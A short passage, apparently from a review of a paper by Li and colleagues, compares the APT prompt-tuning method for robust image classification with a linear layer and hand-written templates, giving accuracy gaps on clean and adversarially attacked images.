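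When labels are plentiful, the linear layer is the better baseline to compare APT with. APT's remaining advantage over it is in clean accuracy, where the class-specific version leads by 4.5 points with all the training data. With one image per class, the class names help more, and APT's shared prompt beats the linear layer by 13.9 points on clean images and 2.9 under attack. The shared prompt beats the hand-written template by only 0.1 points on clean images and about one point under attack.

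For classes or datasets not used in training, the template is a fair baseline, since neither method has labels for the new task. On these, APT leads a single general template by 1.7 points under attack. Li and colleagues didn't compare APT with an ensemble of templates, which would also need no labels.
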